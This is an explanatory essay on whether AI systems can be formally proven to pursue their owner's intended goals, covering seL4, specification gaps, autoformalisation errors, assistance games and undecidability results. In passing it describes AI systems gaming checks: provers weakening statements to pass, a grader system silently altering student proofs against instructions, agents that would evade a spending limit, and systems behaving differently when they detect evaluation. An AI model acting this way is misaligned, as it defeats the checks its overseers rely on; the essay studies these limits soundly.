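# Formal verification of AI systems: can an AI system be proven to always pursue the goals its owner intended?

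## What would it take to prove that an AI system does what its owner intended?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the model covers. Researchers developed it for computer programs and circuits, and engineers have used it on compilers, cryptographic code and the core parts of operating systems. A very ambitious property to prove about an AI system is that it always pursues the goals its owner intended. The owner, or principal, is the person or organisation on whose behalf the system acts. A principal who gives an AI system a bank card or a set of passwords cannot watch every step it takes, and would prefer a guarantee that it will act as intended to a record of good behaviour.

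### Testing and proof

People usually check a program by running it on many inputs and looking at the results. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working paper, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued that such testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none remain, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. He concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points to an exception: if a function has a finite set of inputs, testing all of them can prove it correct.

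Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, gives the example of zlib, a library for compressing files. A general-purpose AI rewrote zlib in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. It then proved that, for every file smaller than one gigabyte and every compression level, decompressing the compressed file gives back the original. The number of such files has about 2.6 billion digits. Tests could cover only a negligible fraction of them, but the proof covers them all because it is based on the code.

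Every theorem in formal verification has the same form:

> For all inputs and environments covered by the model M, the system S satisfies the specification P.

In the zlib theorem, S is the compression and decompression code, M is the set of all files under the size limit together with all compression levels, and P is the statement that the file comes back unchanged. All three are mathematical objects that a person or program wrote down. The specification may not match what the principal intended, and the model may not match the real system and its surroundings. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) focuses on these two gaps in explaining what a machine-checked proof establishes, and adds that a proof checker can detect neither. A third gap is that S may satisfy P even if no one ever finds a proof.

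That last gap appears in verifiers, the procedures that take a system and a specification and either approve the system or decline to. A verifier is *sound* if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and *complete* if it approves every system that satisfies it. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that declines everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Useful verifiers are usually sound but incomplete, so they may decline a system that satisfies the specification. For example, a verifier might approve a shopping program only if it finds an explicit budget check before every payment. It would then decline a program with no such check that buys three fixed items costing 60 pounds in total and stops, even though that program can never exceed a budget of 100 pounds.

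A *proof checker*, a small program that mechanically checks each step, can confirm a proof no matter who wrote it. The result still depends on a *trusted base*, which is everything that has to be right, though nobody has proved it, for the proof to mean what it seems to mean. In pure mathematics this base can be very small. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it over the following day without needing to follow the argument. They confirmed that experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

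They did need to trust the statement and the checkers. Lean is so flexible that a person can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, so the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* asks for an expert to confirm that any newly written statement matches the claim. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recalls that people found a short spike of bugs in the checkers during 2026, once AI models had become good at finding them. The remedy was to run many independent checkers and to build some that are themselves proven correct.

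### A purchasing agent with 100 pounds

Suppose an owner lets an AI agent buy office supplies, with the one rule that it must never spend more than 100 pounds in total. Every payment goes through a short piece of code that tracks the total spent so far, T, which starts at 0. When the agent proposes a purchase at price p, the code checks whether T + p is at most 100. If it is, the code pays and adds p to T. Otherwise, it refuses the purchase.

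The model M contains every possible sequence of proposed purchases, of any length and at any price. The specification P is that the money paid out never exceeds 100 pounds. Aₙ is the amount that has actually left the account after n payments, and Tₙ is the amount on record. The proof shows, by induction on n, that Aₙ = Tₙ and Aₙ ≤ 100.

- **Start.** Before any payment, A₀ = T₀ = 0, which is at most 100.
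- **Step.** Suppose Aₙ = Tₙ ≤ 100, and let p be the price of the next payment. The code makes that payment only if Tₙ + p ≤ 100. Afterwards Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + p and Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + p. These are equal, because Aₙ and Tₙ were, and both are at most 100. A refusal changes neither number.

The property therefore holds after any number of payments. Programmers call a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step an *invariant*, and finding the right one is usually the hard part of a proof. Here the invariant must include both that the record is at most 100 and that it matches the amount actually paid. The first condition alone is too weak, because the record could be wrong.

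These few lines cover infinitely many cases, and they don't depend on how the agent chooses its purchases. The limit would hold even if the proposals came from a neural network that nobody understands, or from one that is trying to overspend.

The theorem also leaves out almost everything else the principal cares about. An agent can satisfy it by spending all 100 pounds on glitter or by buying nothing. If a seller quotes 30 pounds and charges 80, the equation Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + p is false in the real world, and the conclusion no longer follows. The computer may also fail to run the code as written, in quite ordinary ways. The proof treats T and p as numbers of any size, but many machines store whole numbers in 32 bits and wrap round to a negative number when a sum passes 2,147,483,647. On such a machine, with 1 pound already spent, a request for 2,147,483,647 pounds gives a negative total, which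 is less than 100, so the code pays. Two copies of the code running at once can also overspend. If both read a record of 60 pounds and approve a purchase of 40, each check is correct for the record it read, but the total spent is 140 pounds.

### What a complete success looks like

The seL4 verification project took such details seriously. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware and keeps other programs apart. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification prescribes. They wrote the specification mostly in terms of finite machine words to expose size limits like the one above.

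The proof works by *refinement*. The top level is an abstract specification of what each request to the kernel does, the middle level specifies the algorithms and data structures, and the bottom level is the C code. The team proved that every step a lower level can take corresponds to a step the level above allows. Together, these results mean that the C code never behaves in a way the abstract specification rules out. Provided the assumptions hold, the kernel cannot crash and no request can trap it in an endless loop. The model lets user programs change anything they can access in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. This is the same kind of proof as the purchasing agent's on a larger scale, and most of the work again went into invariants. The team proved more than 150 of them, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the first stage of refinement.

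Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools, libraries and research. The proof was 200,000 lines long, which Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, estimates at about 3,500 printed pages. The proof effort exposed 144 defects in the C code. Earlier use of the kernel and work on porting it to another processor had exposed 16. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the proofs have since passed a million lines, that the kernel now runs in production cars, and that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size. If that holds, a specification ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much effort to verify.

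The seL4 proofs rest on a short, public list of assumptions. In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler, the hardware, a few hundred lines of assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on several processors by proving that the machine code matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the rest, along with the assumption that other devices do not overwrite the kernel's memory. Heiser adds that the proofs still cover only a single processor core, so they do not cover the case where two copies of the purchasing code collide.

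The history of the seL4 kernel suggests that these lists deserve attention. According to the project, the kernel's verified code has shown no functional correctness defects in more than 15 years of testing and use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code, and in the assumptions about the hardware and compiler.

Two features of seL4 made the proof possible, and an AI system may lack both. The team could write down what a kernel should do. They also designed the kernel to make the proof easier, for instance by forbidding certain C constructions and allowing interruptions only at a few chosen points. Dijkstra had recommended in 1969 that programmers look for program structures that allow proofs and build from those. Nobody designs the internal structure of a trained neural network with a proof in mind.

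### The claim, word by word

Proving that an AI system will *always pursue* the *goals* its owner *intended* requires much more than proving the 100-pound limit, and each italicized word needs its own mathematics.

"Always" is the theorem's "for all", and it covers only the situations that M describes. A kernel's M is manageable because the kernel interacts with the rest of the computer through a narrow, well-documented interface. An AI system that sends emails and hires contractors needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of its environment and of how its actions affect it, and the theorem then holds only if the world behaves like the model. If the developer retrains the system next month, S changes, and the old theorem no longer applies to the program in use. A principal might settle for a weaker guarantee, such as "with probability at least 99.9 per cent", but proving that requires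 a model with trustworthy probabilities.

"Pursue" is harder, because the spending limit is a prohibition and a system can obey any number of prohibitions by sitting still. Asking for success in every case would be too much, since the shop may be out of paper. A standard way to express pursuit is to compare the system with the best it could have done. Let U be a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events according to how good it is, and let π be the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. The theorem would then be that, in every environment e in M,

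> E[U | π, e] ≥ E[U | π′, e] − ε for every policy π′ available to the system.

This means that no available policy would do better on average than the system's by more than a small margin ε. "Available" has to exclude policies that rely on information the system could not have had, because a policy that happens to guess a hidden fact correctly will beat one that investigates first.

Even with U specified, the inequality describes only what the system does in the environments of M and leaves open what the system is aiming at. MacDermott and colleagues try to connect the two by defining a system as directed at a utility function to the extent that the hypothesis "it is optimising this function" predicts its decisions well. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticise such definitions. If every available move leads to the same outcome, random wandering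 is as good as any plan, and whether the wanderer counts as having a goal depends on how the modeller sets up the problem. It is also hard to separate a goal from a more detailed one that contains it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A verifier may not need an objective measure, since every verification theorem is already relative to a chosen model, but someone still has to choose the definition of "goal", and the theorem will be about that definition.

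Under strong assumptions, observation can reveal what goal a system pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the experimenter sees everything and can design the environments, and if the agent is a perfect maximiser that generalises perfectly to new situations. Real systems meet none of these conditions. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) proved that if a system can detect signs that it is being evaluated, finite behavioural tests can narrow its aims down only to a class of policies that look alike under testing.

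A proof about behaviour is much stronger than a finite set of tests, and if M contained every situation the system would meet, the principal would not need to consider the system's aims. Aims matter because M leaves out some of those situations. Suppose one purchasing agent treats the spending limit as binding and another would get round it if it found a way. In the model, the payment code is the only way to spend money, so the theorem is true of both. If both had the password to the bank's website, the second would exceed the limit and the first would not. To tell them apart beforehand, a theorem would have to be about something inside the system, such as how it represents and ranks outcomes, and it would need a definition linking those internal states to what the system would do in situations that M leaves out.

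The remaining term, "intended", would need a mathematical representation of what the principal had in mind. Heiser, whose seL4 kernel has as thorough a specification as any, regards what people expect of a specification as "inherently informal and thus not formally verifiable". The seL4 team got closer by proving further properties of their specification, such as that it keeps one program's secrets from another, but a person still has to read and agree with the formal statement of each property. Even the purchasing agent's rule has this problem. Its proof doesn't assume that prices are positive, so a refund counts as a payment with a negative price. The agent can spend 100 pounds, get 40 back and spend another 40. The theorem holds at every step, although 140 pounds have gone to sellers. Whether that breaks the rule depends on what the principal meant by "spend", which the principal may never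 have thought about.

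## Can an owner's intentions be written as a mathematical specification?

Verification requires a specification, so someone first has to turn the owner's intentions into a mathematical statement. There are three possibilities. People may be able to define the behaviour they want exactly enough for engineers to turn the definition into a program and check an AI system against it, as they can with a spending limit. They may only manage a precise definition that nobody can compute, such as "do whatever the owner would approve of if they knew every consequence". Or they may never find a satisfactory definition, because what people want is too vague or changes too often.

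Formal verification needs a computable definition of what the owner intends. Mathematicians can prove theorems about an idealised agent that satisfies a precise but uncomputable definition, but those theorems don't apply to any program that can actually run. Few researchers expect a computable definition of everything an owner wants. Parts of an intention may still be definable, and it then matters whether the formal definition matches what the owner meant.

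### True theorems about the wrong thing

A theorem of the form "for every x, if A then B" is *vacuous* when nothing satisfies A. It is true whatever B is, because no x can be a counterexample. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found one in the output of Kimina, a language model trained to translate ordinary mathematical language into Lean. The researchers gave it a deliberately wrong step: 3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3ˣ⁺² is 9 times 3ˣ. Kimina's translation amounts to this:

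> For every natural number x, if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The powers of 3 are 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, so no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. The statement is therefore true, and would still be true with a million in place of 51, so a proof checker will accept a proof of it. In the original step, x is a real number, about 1.465, and for real numbers the statement is false. When given the correct version of the step, with 45, Kimina did make x a real number.

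A specification for an AI system can have the same fault. Suppose a theorem guarantees that whenever the principal confirms an order in writing, the agent places it within a day. If the model of the agent has no way to record a written confirmation, the theorem is true only because its condition is never met, and it guarantees nothing. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is proving instead of finding the bug.

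A reviewer can catch vacuous theorems by asking for a proof that something satisfies their hypotheses, but other faults pass this check. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives several Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function f on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. The faithful version says that there is a point x where f is at least as large as at every point y. Another version swaps the order and says that for every y, there is an x where f is at least as large as at y. This is trivially true, since x can be y itself. The two versions differ in the same way as "one person has a key to every room" and "every room has someone with a key". Lean accepts both as well-formed statements, and a prover can prove both.

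### How often translations go wrong

Autoformalisation is the use of AI to translate ordinary language into a formal one. To measure how often this changes the meaning, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had marked as free of errors. They had a language model alter each step to make it false. AI translators then turned both versions into the formal language Lean, and a separate AI prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step is provable, the translator has silently corrected the step.

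All four specialised translators in the study did this often. Goedel, the best at translating correct steps, was also the most prone to correcting false ones. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce Lean statements that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did it much less. The test can miss errors because it detects a change of meaning only if a true step becomes false or a false one becomes true. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false step into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

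*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for checking students' proofs, shows how these corrections can happen. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 2 per cent of correct steps and 18 per cent of incorrect ones. In 12 cases a student had made a small mistake, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and Lean rejected the literal translation as malformed. The system kept revising the translation until Lean accepted it, and in doing so fixed the student's mistake. It did this despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when the student was wrong.

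A statement *compiles* when Lean accepts it as well formed. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues tested how many compiling translations also keep the original meaning. They asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 statements from university textbooks. It produced a compiling translation for 87.2 per cent of them, but two AI judges agreed that the meaning was right for only 57.7 per cent. Human reviewers checked every compiling translation that the judges had rejected and confirmed that about four-fifths had the wrong meaning.

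One of these errors was in the translation of a textbook claim that a set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of such a matrix as the zero matrix. The set that contains only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions of the translated statement but doesn't contain the identity matrix, so the translation is false even though it compiled.

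When an AI could see Lean's error messages, the share of its translations that compiled rose by 49 percentage points on average, but nearly half of that gain consisted of statements that the judges rejected for having the wrong meaning.

Newer models have closed most of this gap for textbook mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without any tools, produce translations that compile for about 95 per cent of the statements. One AI judge accepted 83 per cent from each model. Two AI reviewers, one of which was Opus 5.5, checked the 54 rejected translations and found only four real errors. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted. The textbooks are public, so both models may have seen them in training.

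Experts usually agree on what a textbook theorem means, even if part of its meaning is unwritten. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, point out that a statement gets its meaning partly from the surrounding material and from unstated conventions. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) adds that an ambiguous sentence may not correspond to any single formal statement. When an owner asks for "a quiet hotel", there is no textbook chapter around the request to settle what "quiet" means.

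Software specifications fall in between. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several programs use at once. Before proving it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that items leave in the order they arrived, that no program ever has to wait for another, or something else. They also cite a study of specifications that language models wrote for Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Some specifications left out assumptions about the input, accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

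### Comparing a model with the real system

The model M can also misrepresent the system it describes. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on describing eleven real software systems in TLA+, a language for modelling programs in which many things happen at once. It checks whether each description is grammatical, runs, matches recordings of the real system, and has the properties the system should have, such as never letting two processes hold the same lock at the same time.

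The team's SIGOPS article, *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, reports results for newer models. Leading models scored close to 100 per cent on grammar, but averaged about 46 per cent on matching the code and 41 per cent on the required properties. When asked to model Etcd, a distributed database, Claude more or less reproduced the appendix of the paper on Raft, the protocol that Etcd uses. In ZooKeeper, which lets a group of servers elect a leader, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's specification kept both, so it could count votes that the real system had discarded. A valid proof about that specification could therefore fail to apply to ZooKeeper.

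This problem looks solvable. SIGOPS also reports that Specula, a specialised agent from the same team, gets full scores on matching the code and on the required properties. The recordings cover only the parts of the code that ran, but they give the agent something to check its work against. Nobody can record an intention in this way. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where a statement can't be automatically compared with its translation because informal language has no formal definition.

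### Why no translator can always be right

Even within mathematics, no program can both produce a faithful translation of every text that has one and recognise every text that has none. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) proved this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with an example that looks trivial. A textbook gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. It then defines r = 1/(n + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

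Any real number r satisfies that identity. But if the equation has a solution for every n, there is no smallest n without a solution, so r doesn't exist. A faithful translator should then decline to translate the remark.

A translator can use Lean without noticing that a definition fails to specify a number. For example, the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n always equals zero when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n satisfies the definition. Lean's operation for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts a proof of the identity for a number that the textbook left undefined.

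To decide whether r exists, a translator has to find out whether there is an n for which no choice of x₁, …, xₖ solves the equation. Trying values can't confirm this, because even a single n leaves infinitely many choices to rule out. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that equations of this kind can encode any computer program, so that a solution exists exactly when the program eventually stops. Bastounis and colleagues used this to prove that, when k is at least nine, no algorithm answers the question correctly for every polynomial. Even a machine that could always tell whether a program will stop would still fail for some polynomials. They also built harder versions of the question by adding more layers of "there is" and "for every" to the definition of n, and there is no limit to how hard these versions can get.

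The theorem applies to a translator that must, for every text, either translate it faithfully or correctly state that no faithful translation exists. It doesn't apply to one that may reply "I don't know", much as a sound verifier may decline to approve a safe system. A translator could also ask the textbook's writer for a proof that n exists. The theorem doesn't rule out translating any particular text correctly, and a principal may need only one specification. It also concerns definitions that don't define anything, which is a much more exact fault than vagueness about what one wants.

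The result counts against the common method of letting an AI revise a translation until Lean accepts it, since Lean may accept a translation even when the text has no faithful translation. Bastounis and colleagues describe a large project of this kind. In 2026 Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Meta had relied mainly on other AI models to check the meaning. It reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but a Lean user who went through that book could not find a formal version without a fatal error.

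### Learning the goal instead of writing it down

Some researchers would rather have the AI learn the goal than ask the owner to specify it. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a mathematical version of this idea, now known as an *assistance game*. Its two players, a human and an AI, receive the same reward, R(s, a, b; θ), when the human takes action a and the AI takes action b in situation s. The human knows the parameter θ, which fixes the reward function, but the AI starts with only a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The AI therefore does well only by doing what the human wants, and it gains from finding out what that is.

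Suppose an AI assistant has to book a train and thinks it equally likely that its principal cares about speed or about price. It sees the principal choose a three-hour journey for 60 pounds over a five-hour journey for 20 pounds. If people choose in line with their goal nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule gives

> P(speed | choice) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

Suppose a suitable booking has a value of 1, an unsuitable one has a value of 0, and interrupting the principal with a question subtracts 0.05. Booking the fast train at once has an expected value of 0.9. Asking first has a value of 0.95, provided the principal answers truthfully, so the assistant asks. If it had seen two such choices, the probability that the fast train is suitable would be about 0.99, and it would book without asking. This behaviour follows from the assistant's uncertainty about the goal, without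 a programmed rule about when to ask.

In this game, θ stands for what the principal intended, and a mathematician can prove that the assistant's policy maximises the expected reward. The designer doesn't have to specify that the principal likes speed, but does have to write down the list of possible goals, the starting probabilities and the nine-in-ten rule, and the proof depends on all three. If the principal actually cares about carbon emissions, the assistant will never learn this, because emissions aren't on its list. The specification can still differ from the principal's intentions if it describes the principal wrongly. An assistance game for a real person can be defined precisely, but nobody can use it to verify a program, because a description of someone with preferences about almost everything would be far too large to write down or compute with.

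The same behaviour can also fit many different goals, though more evidence sometimes helps the assistant tell them apart. If the principal always takes the fastest train, and that train has always had the dining car, the principal may like speed or may like dining cars. The assistant can find out which by seeing what the principal chooses on a day when the dining car is on a slower train.

Another ambiguity remains no matter how many choices the assistant observes. Someone who always picks the option with the highest R makes the same choices as someone who always picks the option with the lowest −R. A principal who takes the fast train may therefore like speed and choose well, or hate speed and choose as badly as possible. Both descriptions predict the same choices, but the assistant should make different bookings in each case. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that preferring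 simpler explanations doesn't solve this, because some of the absurd descriptions are about as simple as the sensible one. The nine-in-ten rule excludes the absurd description, but it is an assumption about human psychology that choices alone can't confirm.

### Norms that tests cannot tell apart

An owner has a similar difficulty in checking which norms an AI has learned. Santos-Grueiro, whose theorem about systems that can detect evaluation came up earlier, gives the example of two agents crossing a bridge over lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere. The other avoids it where there are plenty of guardrails but takes a risky shortcut where there aren't. Both pass all 1,000 tests, but they behave differently in real use, where guardrails are present only half the time.

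The theorem assumes that two such sets of norms exist, leading to the same behaviour in every test but differing elsewhere. This assumption already contains most of the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional rather than universal limit.

He also derives a bound that is more useful to a principal. Let I be how much the AI's observations reveal about whether it is in a test, measured as mutual information. The probability of any action can differ between testing and real use by at most √(2I). If I is 0.02, the difference is at most 20 percentage points. If I is zero, the AI acts the same way on average in both. But its observations include the tasks themselves, so I is small only when the tests closely resemble real use.

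A proof about their code could distinguish the two agents without any tests. Someone would first have to write down the norm "never enter lava", which is easy in a grid world where every square has a label.

### Lists of forbidden outcomes

Some norms for real systems are almost that easy to write down, and a principal may benefit from them without fully specifying their intentions. They could list a few things that must never happen. A bank could require that its AI never send money to an account outside an approved list, and a software company could require that its coding agent never change the live customer database. Managers can read these rules and try them on examples. The rules also need no theory of human psychology, and the purchasing agent's spending limit shows that a proof that the AI will obey such a rule can hold whatever the AI is trying to do.

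An owner who relies on a list of forbidden actions gives up any guarantee that the system will pursue a goal, and has to foresee each harm. If the list bans deleting customer records, the system can still overwrite every record with blanks. Banning overwriting as well would stop it from correcting a misspelt name.

The most important prohibitions are often the hardest to write. A program can check "never pay an unapproved account" because the bank's software records payments and approvals. It has no such record of deception, so a designer has to replace "never deceive a customer" with a rule that a program can check, such as "never quote a price that differs from the price list". An agent can obey that rule and still mislead customers about what they are buying. Even "always accept shutdown", which sounds simple, has been hard to define. The owner gets a guarantee only about the outcomes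 that someone has managed to define, and has to rely on training, testing and supervision for everything else.

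## Is there a general test that separates aligned programs from misaligned ones?

No general test can take the code of an arbitrary AI system and determine, correctly and in finite time, whether that system will ever break a rule such as "never pay an unapproved account," even though the rule is exact enough for a program to check. Logicians have known since 1953 that such a test is impossible for almost any rule about what a program does. Several recent papers apply this result to AI. The result leaves open the possibility of proving that a particular system is safe, because that doesn't require a test that works on every system. Some readers have mistakenly concluded that nobody can prove any AI system safe.

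### The halting problem

The halting problem is the question of whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day or never. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program and input.

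The usual proof starts by assuming that an algorithm D can always correctly determine whether a program stops on a given input. A program is text, so one program can take another's text, or its own, as input. Someone could then write a program G that takes a program's text and uses D to find out whether that program stops when run on its own text. If D's answer is yes, G loops forever, and if it is no, G stops. When G is run on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what D predicts. D is wrong about G, so no algorithm can always be right.

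For some properties, a procedure can identify every program that has the property, but no procedure can identify every program that lacks it. A class of programs is *confirmable* if some procedure eventually approves every program in the class and never approves one outside it, though it may run forever on programs outside the class. The programs that stop are confirmable, because one can run a program and approve it when it stops. If the programs that run forever were also confirmable, one could run both procedures side by side on any program until one of them approved it. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the programs that run forever are not confirmable.

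### From stopping to safety

A simple construction carries this over to safety. Take any computation C and write a program that does two things:

1. It simulates C internally, so that nothing C does reaches the outside world.
2. If the simulation finishes, it pays 1,000 pounds to an unapproved account.

This program obeys the rule exactly when C never finishes. A test that could determine whether every program will ever pay an unapproved account could therefore determine whether every C stops, which Turing proved impossible. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a *reduction*, and it works for any other forbidden act in step 2.

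In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general version. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem says that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable. The proof starts with a program that runs forever and never outputs anything. Suppose this program lacks the property (if not, use the opposite property), and pick a program Q that has the property. To find out whether a program C finishes, write a new program that silently runs C and then behaves like Q. If C finishes, the new program gives the same outputs as Q, so it has the property. If C runs forever, the new program never outputs anything, so it lacks the property. A test for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem.

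Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself. A program can easily check whether another program's text contains a payment instruction, and a program without one can't pay anybody. A verifier that approves only programs without payment instructions is sound, because it never approves a program that pays improperly, but it is incomplete, because it rejects many programs that pay properly. For rules about behaviour, any sound verifier of arbitrary programs has to reject some programs that obey the rule or fail to give an answer for them.

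### A short program whose safety is an open problem

The computation C can be a search for a counterexample to a famous conjecture. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 = 3 + 7. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is a few lines long and easy to read, but it is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture.

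Testing doesn't help, because mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. Pérez-Acle ran the program for a million steps, checking every even number up to 2,000,004, and the safe stayed shut. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

A gatekeeper could ask for a proof of the conjecture, but someone would still have to check the formal statement. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, got six proof checkers to accept a misleading version in which the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 up.

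If someone proves Goldbach's conjecture, the program will be provably safe. This has already happened with a weaker conjecture. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats, and Lean confirmed the proof. Anyone can now certify a program that opens the safe on finding an exception to that statement, which nobody could do before.

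### Prohibitions, secrets and promises

Pérez-Acle's paper is about *gatekeepers*, components that let a program run only if it passes a stated check. An AI assistant writes the programs. The gatekeeper is given the rule, may read the code and has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with a *certificate*, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. He considers three rules. The first is that the program must never open the safe. The second is that it must not leak a secret, so its published report must be the same whichever of two secret memos it received. The third is that it must eventually answer every customer.

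| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either memo | No | No |
| Eventually answer every customer | No | No |
| The same rules, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, at a cost close to T steps |

A certificate that a program opens the safe is the number of steps it takes to do so, and anyone can check it by running the program for that long. No system of certificates can cover every program that never opens the safe. A program that runs a computation C and opens the safe only when C finishes will never open it if C runs forever. Certifying all such programs would therefore confirm, for every computation that runs forever, that it does so, which is impossible.

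With secrets, certificates can't even cover all the violations. Suppose a program publishes a 0 at once if it received the first memo. If it received the second, it runs C and publishes a 0 only if C finishes. This program leaks which memo it received exactly when C runs forever, because readers then see a 0 for the first memo and an empty report for the second. If C finishes, they see a 0 for both. This argument assumes that readers have no clock and can't tell a stopped program from a slow one. With a clock, they could often tell the memos apart by the delay. Certificates can't cover all the compliant programs either, which Pérez-Acle shows using a program that runs C and then publishes the secret.

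There is also no general test that can confirm every program that follows the rule about customers, or one that can confirm every program that breaks it. When the nth customer arrives, one program runs C for n steps. It answers the customer if C hasn't finished by then, and otherwise keeps the customer waiting forever. This program answers everyone if and only if C runs forever. A second program makes every customer wait until C finishes, so it breaks the rule if and only if C runs forever.

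Of the three rules, this one is closest to "pursue the owner's goals", because it requires the program to do something, not just refrain from something. Watching a program can prove that it has broken a prohibition, but a customer's long wait doesn't prove that it has broken this rule, because the answer may still come.

Pérez-Acle also proves that certificates can fully cover exactly those rules about visible behaviour that a finite record of events can settle permanently. One example is "send the owner an itemised list before making any payment". Once a program has sent the list without having paid anyone, nothing it does later can change that. Owners can phrase some rules in this way, although this one doesn't cover whether the payments that follow are sensible.

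Accepting more kinds of certificate would not let a gatekeeper approve every safe program either. For any sound checker, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the checker accepted such a certificate, the program would open the safe, and the checker would have approved an unsafe program. A sound checker never does that, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the checker can't approve it. Its code consists of the checker plus a fixed wrapper, which took fewer than 950 characters for each of the four simple checkers he tried.

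### What a time limit buys

Many real systems limit how long a program may run. If the owner stops every program after T steps, they only need to know whether a program opens the safe within T steps. A gatekeeper can find out by running the program for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions have no outside effect.

Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can save time on every program by reading its code and still always be right. For each T, he constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code. If the verdict is "permitted", the program opens the safe, and if it is "forbidden", the program does nothing. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within T steps is therefore wrong. Pérez-Acle describes the time needed for a correct verdict as essentially the whole limit. More exactly, he proves that it is at least a fixed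 fraction of T on a standard model of a computer, because running one program inside another takes extra steps.

He tried eight gatekeepers against programs written to defeat them, with step limits from 8 to 1,024. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full limit was always right. The other seven were always wrong, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

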